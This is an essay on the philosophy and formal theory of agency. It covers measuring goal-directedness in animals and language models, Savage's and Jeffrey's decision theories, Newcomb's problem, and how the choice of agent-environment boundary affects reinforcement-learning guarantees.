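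Even if we know an agent's goal and know that it pursues that goal perfectly, we may not be able to predict what it will do after an intervention. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works on its current patients. The first succeeds 40% of the time and the second 60%. Doctors want to use the system for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. The system's past behaviour fits a causal model in which the treatments would succeed 20% and 80% of the time in these patients, but also one in which they would succeed 80% and 40% of the time, so we can't tell which treatment it would choose. In the wife's insurance case, choices also did not show what someone believed, but here the uncertainty is about what the system believes would happen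 in conditions it has not met.

Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Without data, the second treatment's advantage could be anything from −100 to 100 percentage points. The data narrow this to between −40 and 80. In other cases, Bellot and colleagues can rule out a decision, especially if the new conditions were common in the old data.

### The intentional stance and the broken thermostat

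The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the *intentional stance*. To take this stance, we work out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have in its position, and predict that it will act rationally on them. We can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics and an alarm clock from its design, but the intentional stance usually works better for people.

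Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe every system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can count as having the goal of doing so. A rock can count as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues include that principle among the commitments they call arbitrary.

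They make the same argument about whether a system adapts as about its boundary and the source of its actions. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold. It adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires a change in the rule that connects temperature to heating, because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

Defenders of the intentional stance can reply that some goals predict far more than others. Saying that the broken thermostat "wants 20°" adds nothing to saying that it "is stuck at 20°". But if we know that the commuter wants to catch her bus, we can predict what she will do if the stop moves, the road closes or a neighbour offers her a lift. Her goal summarises a long list of responses in a few words. A working thermostat falls in between, since the rule "heat the room when it is below 20°" is about as short as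 the goal "keep the room at 20°".

This reply seems right, although it does not remove the dependence on a standard. Someone has to decide that prediction and brevity matter, and how useful a goal is depends on who is predicting. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle in our bodies and so would not need to attribute goals to us. But once we have chosen the standard, whether a goal shortens the description of a system's behaviour is a fact about that system. A goal does this for the commuter but not for the broken thermostat, so calling the standard arbitrary makes the conclusion sound more subjective than it is.

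A more serious limitation is that the stance doesn't explain why its predictions succeed. Several goals may predict an agent's behaviour so far equally well but lead to different predictions about what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and we want to measure how strongly its behaviour suggests that cheese is its goal. For each success rate the mouse could have, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. They then choose the behaviour that best predicts what the mouse does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that behaviour gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing.

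A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. Its perverse twin, which always *avoids* the cheese, also scores 0.69, because reversing the sign of the utility function leaves the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, but this assumes that an agent that reliably avoids something does not want it.

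They tested the measure on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal beside a cliff while wind blows it off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal area and scored agents that were optimal for the larger goal. The score for the true goal fell, because a larger area is easier to reach by accident. When the method searched for a goal itself, the score stayed high, because the agents went to the nearest part of the area and a narrower goal explained this better. The goal that best explains behaviour may therefore be narrower than the one that produced it.

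Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think such problems are fundamental. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that a score measures only how well a model fits a system, not how goal-directed the system objectively is. The grid result supports their point about how finely to specify a goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. This weakens another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections, that when there is no cheese, a mouse wandering at random counts as pursuing it because no other behaviour would pursue it better.

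The score also depends on which variables the goal can be about. Any agent whose moves are fully predictable gets the maximum score if its goal can be to make exactly those moves, which is the "each act for its own sake" explanation. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over results, such as getting the cheese, but a researcher who picks the wrong results may miss a real goal. *Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau and others (2018), instead gives complicated utility functions a lower prior probability and calculates the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent rather than a device. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is under a sampling method that favours goal-directed policies with how likely it is under one that favours them less.

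None of these scores separates an unmotivated mouse from one with a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to do this by measuring competence separately:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given the agent's abilities − random result)

In one experiment, language models were asked to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks, using measurements that were accurate only on average. A separate task tested each model's measuring skill. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model's skill would allow 17.25 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random towers divided by the gain its skill would allow, which is 1.5/2.25, or about 0.67.

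Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models may have made less effort, but the researchers acknowledge that developers may also have trained them to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that also had the goal of being quick or brief could be pursuing both goals perfectly. The formula therefore separates competence from motivation only if we already know what the agent is trying to do.

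### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent's internal workings may show what its actions do not. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. If we could read her algorithm and see that it calculated her odds from the cards, we would know that she wanted the money. But we would have to be sure that the part labelled "cards" really represented the cards.

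Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how the language model GPT-OSS-20B found its way across a grid to a goal. They trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps had at most about three quarters of the squares correct, but they usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their real positions.

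The researchers then checked each move against both the real grid and the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. They take this as evidence that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. The model has only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the real grid accounted for the model's moves better than the map did. Editing the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the edit covered every layer at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information the map captures.

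The commuter's problem also arises in another of their experiments, in which the researchers put a useless key in the grid. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could be a bias that distracts the model from its goal or a second goal of collecting keys, and we could not tell which from a better map of the grid.

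## Must acts be kept apart from states of the world?

In Savage's theory, nothing can be both an act and a state of the world. Savage (1972) introduces the division in *The Foundations of Statistics* with the example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook must use the sixth egg now or waste it.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
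| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The cook can do three things, but with two states and six different consequences, there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions from states to consequences. Savage's theorem requires the cook to rank all of these functions as acts, including one that produces a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Decision theorists call this requirement the *rectangular field assumption*.

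### Why the theorem needs impossible acts

Savage's proof first finds the agent's probabilities and then her utilities. Gaifman and Liu point out in *Context-dependent Utilities* that finding the probabilities requires only two prizes, one better than the other, because every bet can use the same two.

Finding the utilities requires much more. We give the six-egg omelette a utility of 1 and no omelette a utility of 0, then look for a bet between them that the cook finds exactly as good as a five-egg omelette for certain. If that bet gives her the six-egg omelette with probability 0.8 and no omelette otherwise, the five-egg omelette has a utility of 0.8. "A five-egg omelette for certain" is a *constant act*, which has the same consequence in every state, and the proof needs a constant act for every consequence. Gaifman and Liu observe that a constant act for the six-egg omelette would take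 a miracle, since it would have to produce a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten.

Describing the consequences more fully makes the problem worse. In another of Savage's examples, someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. Owning the racket can't be a consequence, because whether it is better than owning the bathing suit depends on whether there is water nearby, and Savage's axioms require the ranking of consequences to be the same in every state. He therefore uses fuller descriptions, such as a refreshing swim with friends, but nobody can have a refreshing swim where there is no water. The more a description includes, the fewer the states in which it could come true, so the detail needed to satisfy the axiom about ranking also makes more of the constant acts Savage needs impossible.

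Gaifman and Liu prove a version of the theorem that needs only two constant acts. They match each whole act to a bet between the two fixed prizes, instead of finding the utility of each consequence separately. The cook can then compare breaking the egg into the bowl with a bet on winning a dollar, without having to imagine a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. Their version covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, which is enough for any decision a person is likely to face.

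### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni make two demands on a model of an agent who sees herself as part of the physical world. *Richness* requires the model to include every proposition she can entertain, including propositions about herself. *Austerity* requires it to leave out whatever she is certain cannot happen.

In Savage's framework, a cook deciding whether to break an egg into a bowl has no probability for "I will break the egg into the bowl", because acts are not events. She also has to rank absurd acts, such as one that makes a nuclear war depend on a coin toss. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework does better on both counts, because it treats her acts as propositions, which have probabilities like any others, and doesn't require her to rank acts that nobody could perform.

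The two failures are separate, though. Gaifman and Liu remove many of the impossible acts while keeping acts and states apart, so austerity alone is a weak reason to merge them. Richness is the better reason, because removing impossible acts in this way doesn't give the cook a probability for her own act.

Bolker's axioms also require something unrealistic, that the agent can divide every proposition further. Joyce defends this in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* by reading it as requiring only that her preferences could be *extended* to a more detailed set of propositions. For example, a cook who has never wondered whether her neighbour is whistling could start to. This defence doesn't work for constant acts, because further thought can't make them possible.

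Austerity also prevents comparisons between acts that an agent is certain she won't perform. Suppose the cook becomes certain that she will throw the egg away. The other two acts then have probability zero, and Jeffrey's formula leaves their desirability undefined because it would have to divide by zero. But people often compare acts they have ruled out, for instance when they explain that their second choice was still better than their third. Joyce's chapter recommends a kind of conditional probability that is defined even when the condition has probability zero. This seems worth having, although it readmits possibilities that austerity was meant to exclude.

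### Newcomb's problem

Some decisions are hard to state if acts have no probabilistic connection to states. The best known is Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. Whichever she does, there is a 99% chance that the prediction was correct.

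| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she cares only about her average winnings. If the states are independent of her act, each column has the same probability whichever act she chooses. Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. If q is one half, the values are $500,000 and $501,000.

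If we condition the states on her act instead, the values are

Opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Now she should take the opaque box alone, and the same is true for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

The first calculation has no place for the predictor's accuracy. A modeller who wants to use Savage's formula can find one by replacing the columns with "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong":

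| | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each column again has a single probability, but the values are $990,000 and $11,000. Savage's formula therefore ranks the two acts in opposite orders depending on which states the modeller lists.

Savage's requirement that states be causally independent of acts excludes the new table, because the agent's act affects whether the predictor is right. If the opaque box is full, taking it alone makes the predictor right and taking both makes the predictor wrong. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* describes how Allan Gibbard turned this requirement into two explicit conditions. The agent must be certain that each state would be the same whatever she did, and that an act and a state together settle everything she cares about.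 The states "full" and "empty" meet both conditions. But both conditions concern her beliefs about cause and effect, so the theory no longer starts only from preferences between acts.

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn assumes that decision theorists had been causal decision theorists all along, and that this was recognized as a position only when Jeffrey offered what looked like an alternative.

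### One framework, two rules

Jeffrey's framework is a way to represent beliefs and desires. It does not by itself tell anyone what to do. *Evidential decision theory* adds the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest desirability, while *causal decision theory* adds the rule that she should choose the act that would bring about the best results. Skyrms (1990) states both in a single Jeffrey framework by treating acts and states as two ways of dividing up the same possibilities. Let A be an act and let the Ks be states that she can't influence. The evidential and causal values of A are

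V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(K and A)

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(K and A)

The formulas differ only in whether the probability of a state is conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem, V is $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both. To calculate U, we need her probability that the opaque box is full, which depends on what she expects to do. If she is 90% sure she will take only the opaque box, her probability that it is full is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. U is then $892,000 for taking only the opaque box and $893,000 for taking both.

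Joyce's chapter proves one representation theorem that can support either rule. It replaces ordinary probability with probability *under a supposition*. The agent can suppose that she takes both boxes by treating this as something she has just learned, and conclude that the opaque box is probably empty. Or she can suppose that she makes it true, which leaves the contents of the box as they are. On this view, the two theories agree about what makes an outcome valuable but disagree about which kind of supposition an agent should use to evaluate her acts.

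Jeffrey's probabilities and desirabilities don't encode which propositions an act can influence, so the causal theorist has to add that information. *Decision and foreknowledge*, for example, gives the agent a probability for each of her acts and adds separate functions that measure the acts' causal powers. Merging acts and states into one set of propositions therefore doesn't solve Newcomb's problem, but it lets us state both answers and see exactly where they differ. Someone who favours the causal answer still has to distinguish what depends on the act from what doesn't, but this is now a distinction within the agent's beliefs rather than between two kinds of object.

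People who accept the causal rule can still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take only the opaque box. He uses *reflexive* decision models, which also represent how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act.

### Can she predict her own choice?

All of this assumes that an agent can assign a probability to an act while deciding whether to perform it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that she should not, a view Levi sums up by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

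One of their arguments assumes that someone's probability for an event is the rate at which she would bet on it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's version, which we can apply to the walker from the umbrella decision. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her and leaving it is worth 4. Suppose she is offered a bet that costs 2 and pays 4 if she leaves it. She accepts, because she can then leave the umbrella and end up with 4 + 2 = 6. If the bet instead costs 0.5 and pays 1, she refuses, because leaving the umbrella would bring her only 4.5. Her choices differ because the second bet's gain is too small to make up for leaving the umbrella. But both bets cost half of what they pay, so if she had a betting rate, she would treat them alike.

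Rabinowicz objects that this argument relies on the assumption that she will follow through. If she might accept the bet and then pick up the umbrella out of habit, she has a reason to be careful. A better version of the argument needs only the premise that *offering* the bet makes her more likely to leave the umbrella. Rabinowicz accepts that version but draws a different conclusion, that probabilities aren't always betting rates. This seems right, because she can have a probability for leaving the umbrella even if offering the bet changes it and so measures it badly.

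Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that if an agent assigns probabilities to her options, the principles of rational choice no longer rule out any of them. Suppose we offer the walker a bet that wins her a prize if she takes the umbrella, which she prefers to do anyway. She controls whether she wins, so she should pay any price up to the prize's full value for the bet. Her betting rate for taking the umbrella is therefore 1. If that is also her probability, she is certain that she will take it. Levi also holds that an act she is certain not to perform is not an option for her. Leaving the umbrella is then not an option, so the advice to take it rules nothing out.

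Rabinowicz replies that she would pay the full price only for the bet *together with* taking the umbrella. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt that he will swerve. Levi answers that someone who is really deliberating controls the whole combination and has no such doubt.

Levi may well be right about that, but the argument still depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, which Levi explicitly calls a supposition. Levi also grants that an agent could assign probabilities to her options without incoherence. The complaint is that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", because she could not use them to calculate expected values. Since Rabinowicz admits that there are no ordinary betting rates for one's options, and Levi admits that options could have probabilities of some sort, the remaining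 disagreement is mostly about whether those probabilities would be of any use to the agent.

Rabinowicz gives three reasons to keep these probabilities. First, the walker may have good evidence at breakfast about what she will do at noon. Levi allows her to predict later choices, and the evidence doesn't disappear when noon comes. Second, she can save effort by not thinking hard about an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. Third, the probabilities explain why some decisions are unstable. In Death in Damascus, a traveller learns that Death has predicted whether the traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting in the predicted city. Suppose the predictions are 99% accurate. If the traveller is 70% sure of staying in Damascus, there is about a 70% chance that Death is waiting there, so Aleppo looks safer. If that makes the traveller 90% sure of going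 to Aleppo, there is an 89% chance that Death is there, so Damascus looks safer.

Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure these probabilities. The walker commits to a bet on leaving the umbrella without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell the bet. The bet then gives her no extra reason to leave or take the umbrella, and if she guards against the worst case, she will accept only when the price divided by the prize equals her probability of leaving it. Rabinowicz concedes that an agent would almost never be completely ignorant of which side she will have to take.

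According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce agrees with Rabinowicz that such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also defends them, and Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* replies that the matter is complicated.

The answer also affects the probabilities of states. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who thinks there is a 30% chance that the opaque box is full must think there is a (0.30 − 0.01)/0.98, or about 30%, chance that she will take it alone. If she can't have a probability for her act, she can't have one for the contents of the box either. The evidential rule could still be applied, because it uses only the conditional probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, although Rabinowicz notes that Jeffrey's axioms would have to be much weaker to allow the gaps. The causal rule is harder to apply because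 it uses the unconditional probability. It can still recommend taking both boxes, which pays $1,000 more in either state, but it gives no recommendation for the traveller in Damascus.

### Finding consequences among events

Whether something is an act or a state also depends on whose decision we are modelling. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, add to Savage's omelette example a shopkeeper who knew whether the sixth egg was rotten and chose to sell it. The shopkeeper's acts are states for the cook, and the cook's acts are states for the shopkeeper, who will keep a customer if the cook throws a rotten egg away without looking. To study how the two reason about each other, we need one set of states that describes what both of them do. The economist Robert Aumann introduced such states in 1987, but he took the probabilities over them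 from Savage's theory, which supplies probabilities only for states that exclude the agent's own act.

Samet and Schmeidler fill this gap for a single agent. They fix the agent's act, so that each state determines a consequence, and ask which events she would prefer to learn have happened. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, which may accept it, ask for revisions or reject it. She may hope that Alice handles it rather than Bob, because Alice is more likely to accept it.

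The modeller can identify consequences from how desirable the agent finds each event. An event counts as a consequence if adding detail never changes its desirability but broadening it does. Eve finds "the paper is accepted" exactly as desirable as "the paper is accepted and Alice handled it", or any other more detailed version, but more desirable than "the paper is accepted or rejected". "Alice handles the paper" is not a consequence, because Eve cares what Alice decides, so adding that detail changes its desirability. The method would find no consequences if every event had better and worse versions, as Broome suspected of the refreshing swim.

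If Eve's ranking of events satisfies seven axioms, more than one pair of probability and utility functions represents it. Suppose one pair gives acceptance, revision and rejection probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Probabilities of 0.26, 0.42 and 0.32 with utilities of 10, about 6.2 and 0 fit the same ranking. According to the second pair, Eve is more optimistic but would gain less if the paper were accepted rather than sent back for revision. The ranking fixes only the probabilities conditional on a consequence, such as the chance that Alice handled the paper given that it was accepted.

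Samet and Schmeidler recover a unique pair by comparing Eve's rankings for many acts. To do this they assume, among other axioms, that she ranks events by likelihood in the same way whichever act she performs. This reintroduces Savage's separation of acts from states as an assumption about her attitudes. An agent in Newcomb's problem violates it if she thinks a full box is likely given one act and unlikely given the other.

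### Finding states in the agent's own words

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) derives states and outcomes from the agent's preferences instead of assuming them. The agent has a list of simple actions, such as buying 100 shares, and a list of *tests*, which are statements about the world that may be true or false. She chooses between short programs built from these, for example "if the noon price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else buy none". If her preferences between programs satisfy certain axioms, there is a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability function and a utility function that together represent her as maximising expected utility.

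The cook's version of this model has no act that turns a rotten egg into a good omelette. It does include "if the egg is rotten, throw it away, else break it into the bowl", which she can easily understand, though she must check the egg to carry it out. The model still distinguishes actions, which the agent can take, from tests, which she can make about the world. It doesn't use lists of complete states and final results, which few people could write down for a decision as complicated as buying shares.

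Like the probabilities in Jeffrey's theory, the states and outcomes are not unique. Blume and colleagues stress that many different Savage tables can represent the same decision. They cite a result by the economist Konrad Grabiszewski that if someone's preferences in a finite table are complete, transitive and never favour an act with worse results, then some Savage table represents them as maximising expected utility, even if the original table does not. An experiment that finds people violating expected utility has therefore tested both their rationality and the experimenter's list of states.

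This matters for *framing effects*, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Two tests may pick out the same event for the experimenter but different events for the person choosing. We can then describe that person as consistent, but with a different set of states in mind. A modeller who is always allowed to do this can make almost anyone look rational, just as splitting consequences made cyclic preferences look rational. Blume and colleagues accept this and propose starting from the flexible model, then adding axioms that evidence could refute.

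### Small worlds

Savage's states are supposed to settle everything the agent cares about, and we can divide any state that doesn't. When the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg would ruin the whole omelette, Savage replaces the two states with four. Later decisions can be built into the act, so "break it into the bowl" becomes "break it into the bowl and, if that goes wrong, have toast". If we carry this to the limit, the agent makes only one decision in her life, the choice of a complete plan for every possible future. Savage calls this task "utterly ridiculous" for human beings, who could not even plan a picnic that way. People divide the *grand world* into *small worlds* and solve one small problem at a time.

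In a small world, the consequences are really gambles. Savage's example is Jones, who is thinking of buying a convertible. How much Jones will enjoy owning it depends on whether he gets a long vacation somewhere warm, so owning it is a gamble even though it looks like a definite result.

Ignoring how a prize's value depends on the state of the world can reverse a choice. Suppose Jones may have one of two free raffle tickets. One wins a convertible if his employer has a good year, which he gives a probability of 0.4, and the other wins it if the year is bad. He will get a vacation only in a good year, so the convertible is worth 10 to him then and 2 otherwise. The first ticket therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the second 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so he should take the first. If the convertible is instead given its average value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 in both states, the first ticket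 comes to 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08 and the second to 0.6 × 5.2 = 3.12, so the second has the higher expected value.

| | Convertible always worth 5.2 | Value depends on the year |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket for a good year | 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Ticket for a bad year | 0.6 × 5.2 = 3.12 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |

The coarse description favours the ticket for a bad year, and the finer one favours the ticket for a good year.

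Jones himself will choose the good-year ticket if he has the vacation in mind. An observer who knows only the small world will then misread him. Savage shows that an agent's choices in a small world can satisfy all the axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. If g and h are two small-world consequences and h is better, the observer infers that an event B has the probability

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

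where E is the average utility in the grand world. For Jones, h is the convertible and g is nothing, so Q(good year) = 0.4 × 10/5.2, or about 0.77, instead of 0.4. The wife's insurance produced the same kind of error, but there the value of money varied openly with her husband's health. Here the variation is hidden inside a consequence that looks the same in every state.

The two probabilities agree if the gap in value between the consequences doesn't depend on the event. A draw of numbered tickets from a drum usually meets this condition, because the numbers have nothing to do with how much anyone will enjoy the prize. But we would generally need the grand world to check it. Savage thought it unlikely that a misleading small world would fool anyone, but admitted that the lack of a usable test was "ground for caution". He could offer only judgement and experience as a general guide to choosing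 small worlds.

Jeffrey's theory avoids the reversal because it is partition invariant. The desirability of "I win the convertible and it is a good year" already takes the likely vacation into account. The causal rule, however, gives the right answer only if the modeller chooses suitable states. Joyce has argued that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory fails for small-world decisions for this sort of reason. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, proposes to repair it with causal models, which represent an act as an intervention on one variable among several.

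## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

A causal model can represent an act as an intervention on one variable, but the modeller has to decide which variables belong to the agent. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick. If she uses it to feel her way through a dark room, she acts and observes through the stick, so it makes sense to count it as part of her. If she looks at the stick instead, it makes more sense to count it as part of her environment. Abel and colleagues cite this example to argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries.

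The same question arises in software, where theorists can study it exactly. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play Atari video games. A preprocessing step shrinks each screen image before a neural network uses it to choose a move. We can count this step as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. The program runs the same way under either description.

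### What depends on the boundary

Theorists often describe such a program as learning Q*(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Moving the boundary changes what counts as a state. If two large images shrink to the same small one, Q* can give them different values for the same action when the shrinking happens in the agent, but must give them the same value when it happens in the environment.

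Suppose that in the umbrella decision the day's weather is settled by breakfast, but the walker can't see it. If the modeller leaves the weather out of the state, the walker's best policy is always to take the umbrella, which is worth 5 a day. If the modeller includes the weather and treats the walker's inability to see it as her own limitation, the optimal policy is to take the umbrella only when it will rain, which is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Always taking the umbrella is worth 5 either way, so the modeller's choice determines whether that policy is optimal or 2 a day short of optimal.

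Jiang lists the quantities that depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment, including the optimal policy, its value, and the value of any policy from a particular state. The average reward that a fixed policy earns from the start of a task does not depend on the boundary, because we can estimate it by running the policy many times without deciding where the agent ends.

In the extreme case, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the environment's starting state contains the result of every future random event. In a video game, this state would include the random number generator. Nothing afterwards is random, and the optimal policy is that of an agent who knows all these results in advance.

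### Two guarantees for one algorithm

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely contexts, A and B, and one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has a list of candidate functions for predicting rewards and picks the one with the smallest average squared error on its data. Here the only candidate predicts 0.5 in both contexts, so the learner cannot distinguish them. We could equally well describe this as one context in which the action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

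A standard theorem guarantees that the learner will earn, on average, at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v* is the average reward of the optimal policy. C is large if the data rarely include some action, and is 1 in this example. ε is the error from limited data, which we can take to be 0. ε_approx is the average squared difference between the true expected rewards and the closest candidate.

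| | One context | Two contexts |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 0.5 | 1 in A, 0 in B |
| Learner's prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 in both |
| Average squared difference | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guaranteed average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 |

The learner has only one action, so it earns 0.5 on average whichever description we use. But with two contexts, the theorem guarantees only −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is below 0.

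Jiang's remedy is to state the theorem's assumptions using only quantities that don't depend on where we draw the boundary. A candidate function's output on each item of data is one such quantity. The assumptions can therefore refer to averages of these outputs, and of rewards, over data that the learner's policies could produce. They can't refer to the expected reward in a particular state, because the boundary determines which situations count as the same state.

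The standard guarantee has no penalty for approximation only if some candidate gives the correct expected reward in every state, which makes ε_approx zero. Jiang instead assumes that some candidate meets two conditions:

- Its average prediction equals the average reward under every policy the learner might adopt.
- Any other candidate's average squared error exceeds its own by exactly the average squared difference between the two candidates.

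The function that always predicts 0.5 meets both conditions under either description, so the guarantee is now 0.5 under both. Without the condition on squared error, the learner might reject a candidate whose averages are right. Suppose both contexts yield 0.5, and one candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B while another predicts 0.6 in both. The first has the right average, but its squared error is 0.25 compared with 0.01, so the learner picks the second.

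The drawback of this approach is that the guarantee compares the learner with the policy that its own best candidate recommends, rather than with the optimal policy. For the walker, the benchmark would be the 5 she can achieve, not the 7 that would require foresight. That seems to be the more useful comparison anyway. Jiang proves a similar result for *fitted Q-iteration*, a method for tasks with many steps.

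Researchers can also use data to test the new assumptions, whereas they often can't tell from data whether a candidate is right in every state. Suppose a learner always predicts 0.5, and no image appears twice in its data. Each reward might be a coin toss, in which case the prediction equals the expected reward. Or the image might determine the reward, in which case the prediction is off by 0.5 every time. The data would look the same in both cases. Researchers can estimate the averages in Jiang's assumptions, although checking every candidate and every policy could take a lot of computation. Jiang does not want researchers to give up boundary-dependent analyses, which make stronger assumptions and are easier to carry out.

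The choice of boundary has practical consequences when one system learns from another that has more information. Some researchers have trained networks to play Atari games by imitating a planner that copies the computer's memory, which can include the random number generator. Jiang proves that demonstrations from such an expert can be useless. In an example adapted from the proof, a game ends at two doors, one of which hides a prize. Certain earlier moves raise the chance that the prize is on the left from 50% to 90%. A player who can't see through the doors should make those moves and then go left. An expert who can see through them wins every time without those moves, so its demonstrations may leave out what the learner most needs.

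### Finding agents by experiment

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a boundary may only mean choosing which system to ask about. The person with the stick and the person without it are different systems, so different conclusions about them wouldn't conflict. Abel and colleagues therefore also argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on a frame. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could describe falling as something the wall does, but the cause seems to lie in the ball and its operator. When a bird flaps its wings, the cause seems to lie in the bird.

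To support this claim, they cite a method for finding agents in a causal model. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that something is an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3.

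An experimenter can change how the world works and give the mouse enough trials to learn the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should start going left. If the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes the mouse slide the wrong way 75% of the time, the mouse should also start going left, so that it usually ends up on the right. These changes in policy are the evidence that the mouse is an agent.

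Further experiments distinguish what the mouse wants from the means it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The mouse's response to changes in the cheese's location shows that it values the cheese for its own sake, because getting the cheese has no further effect in the model.

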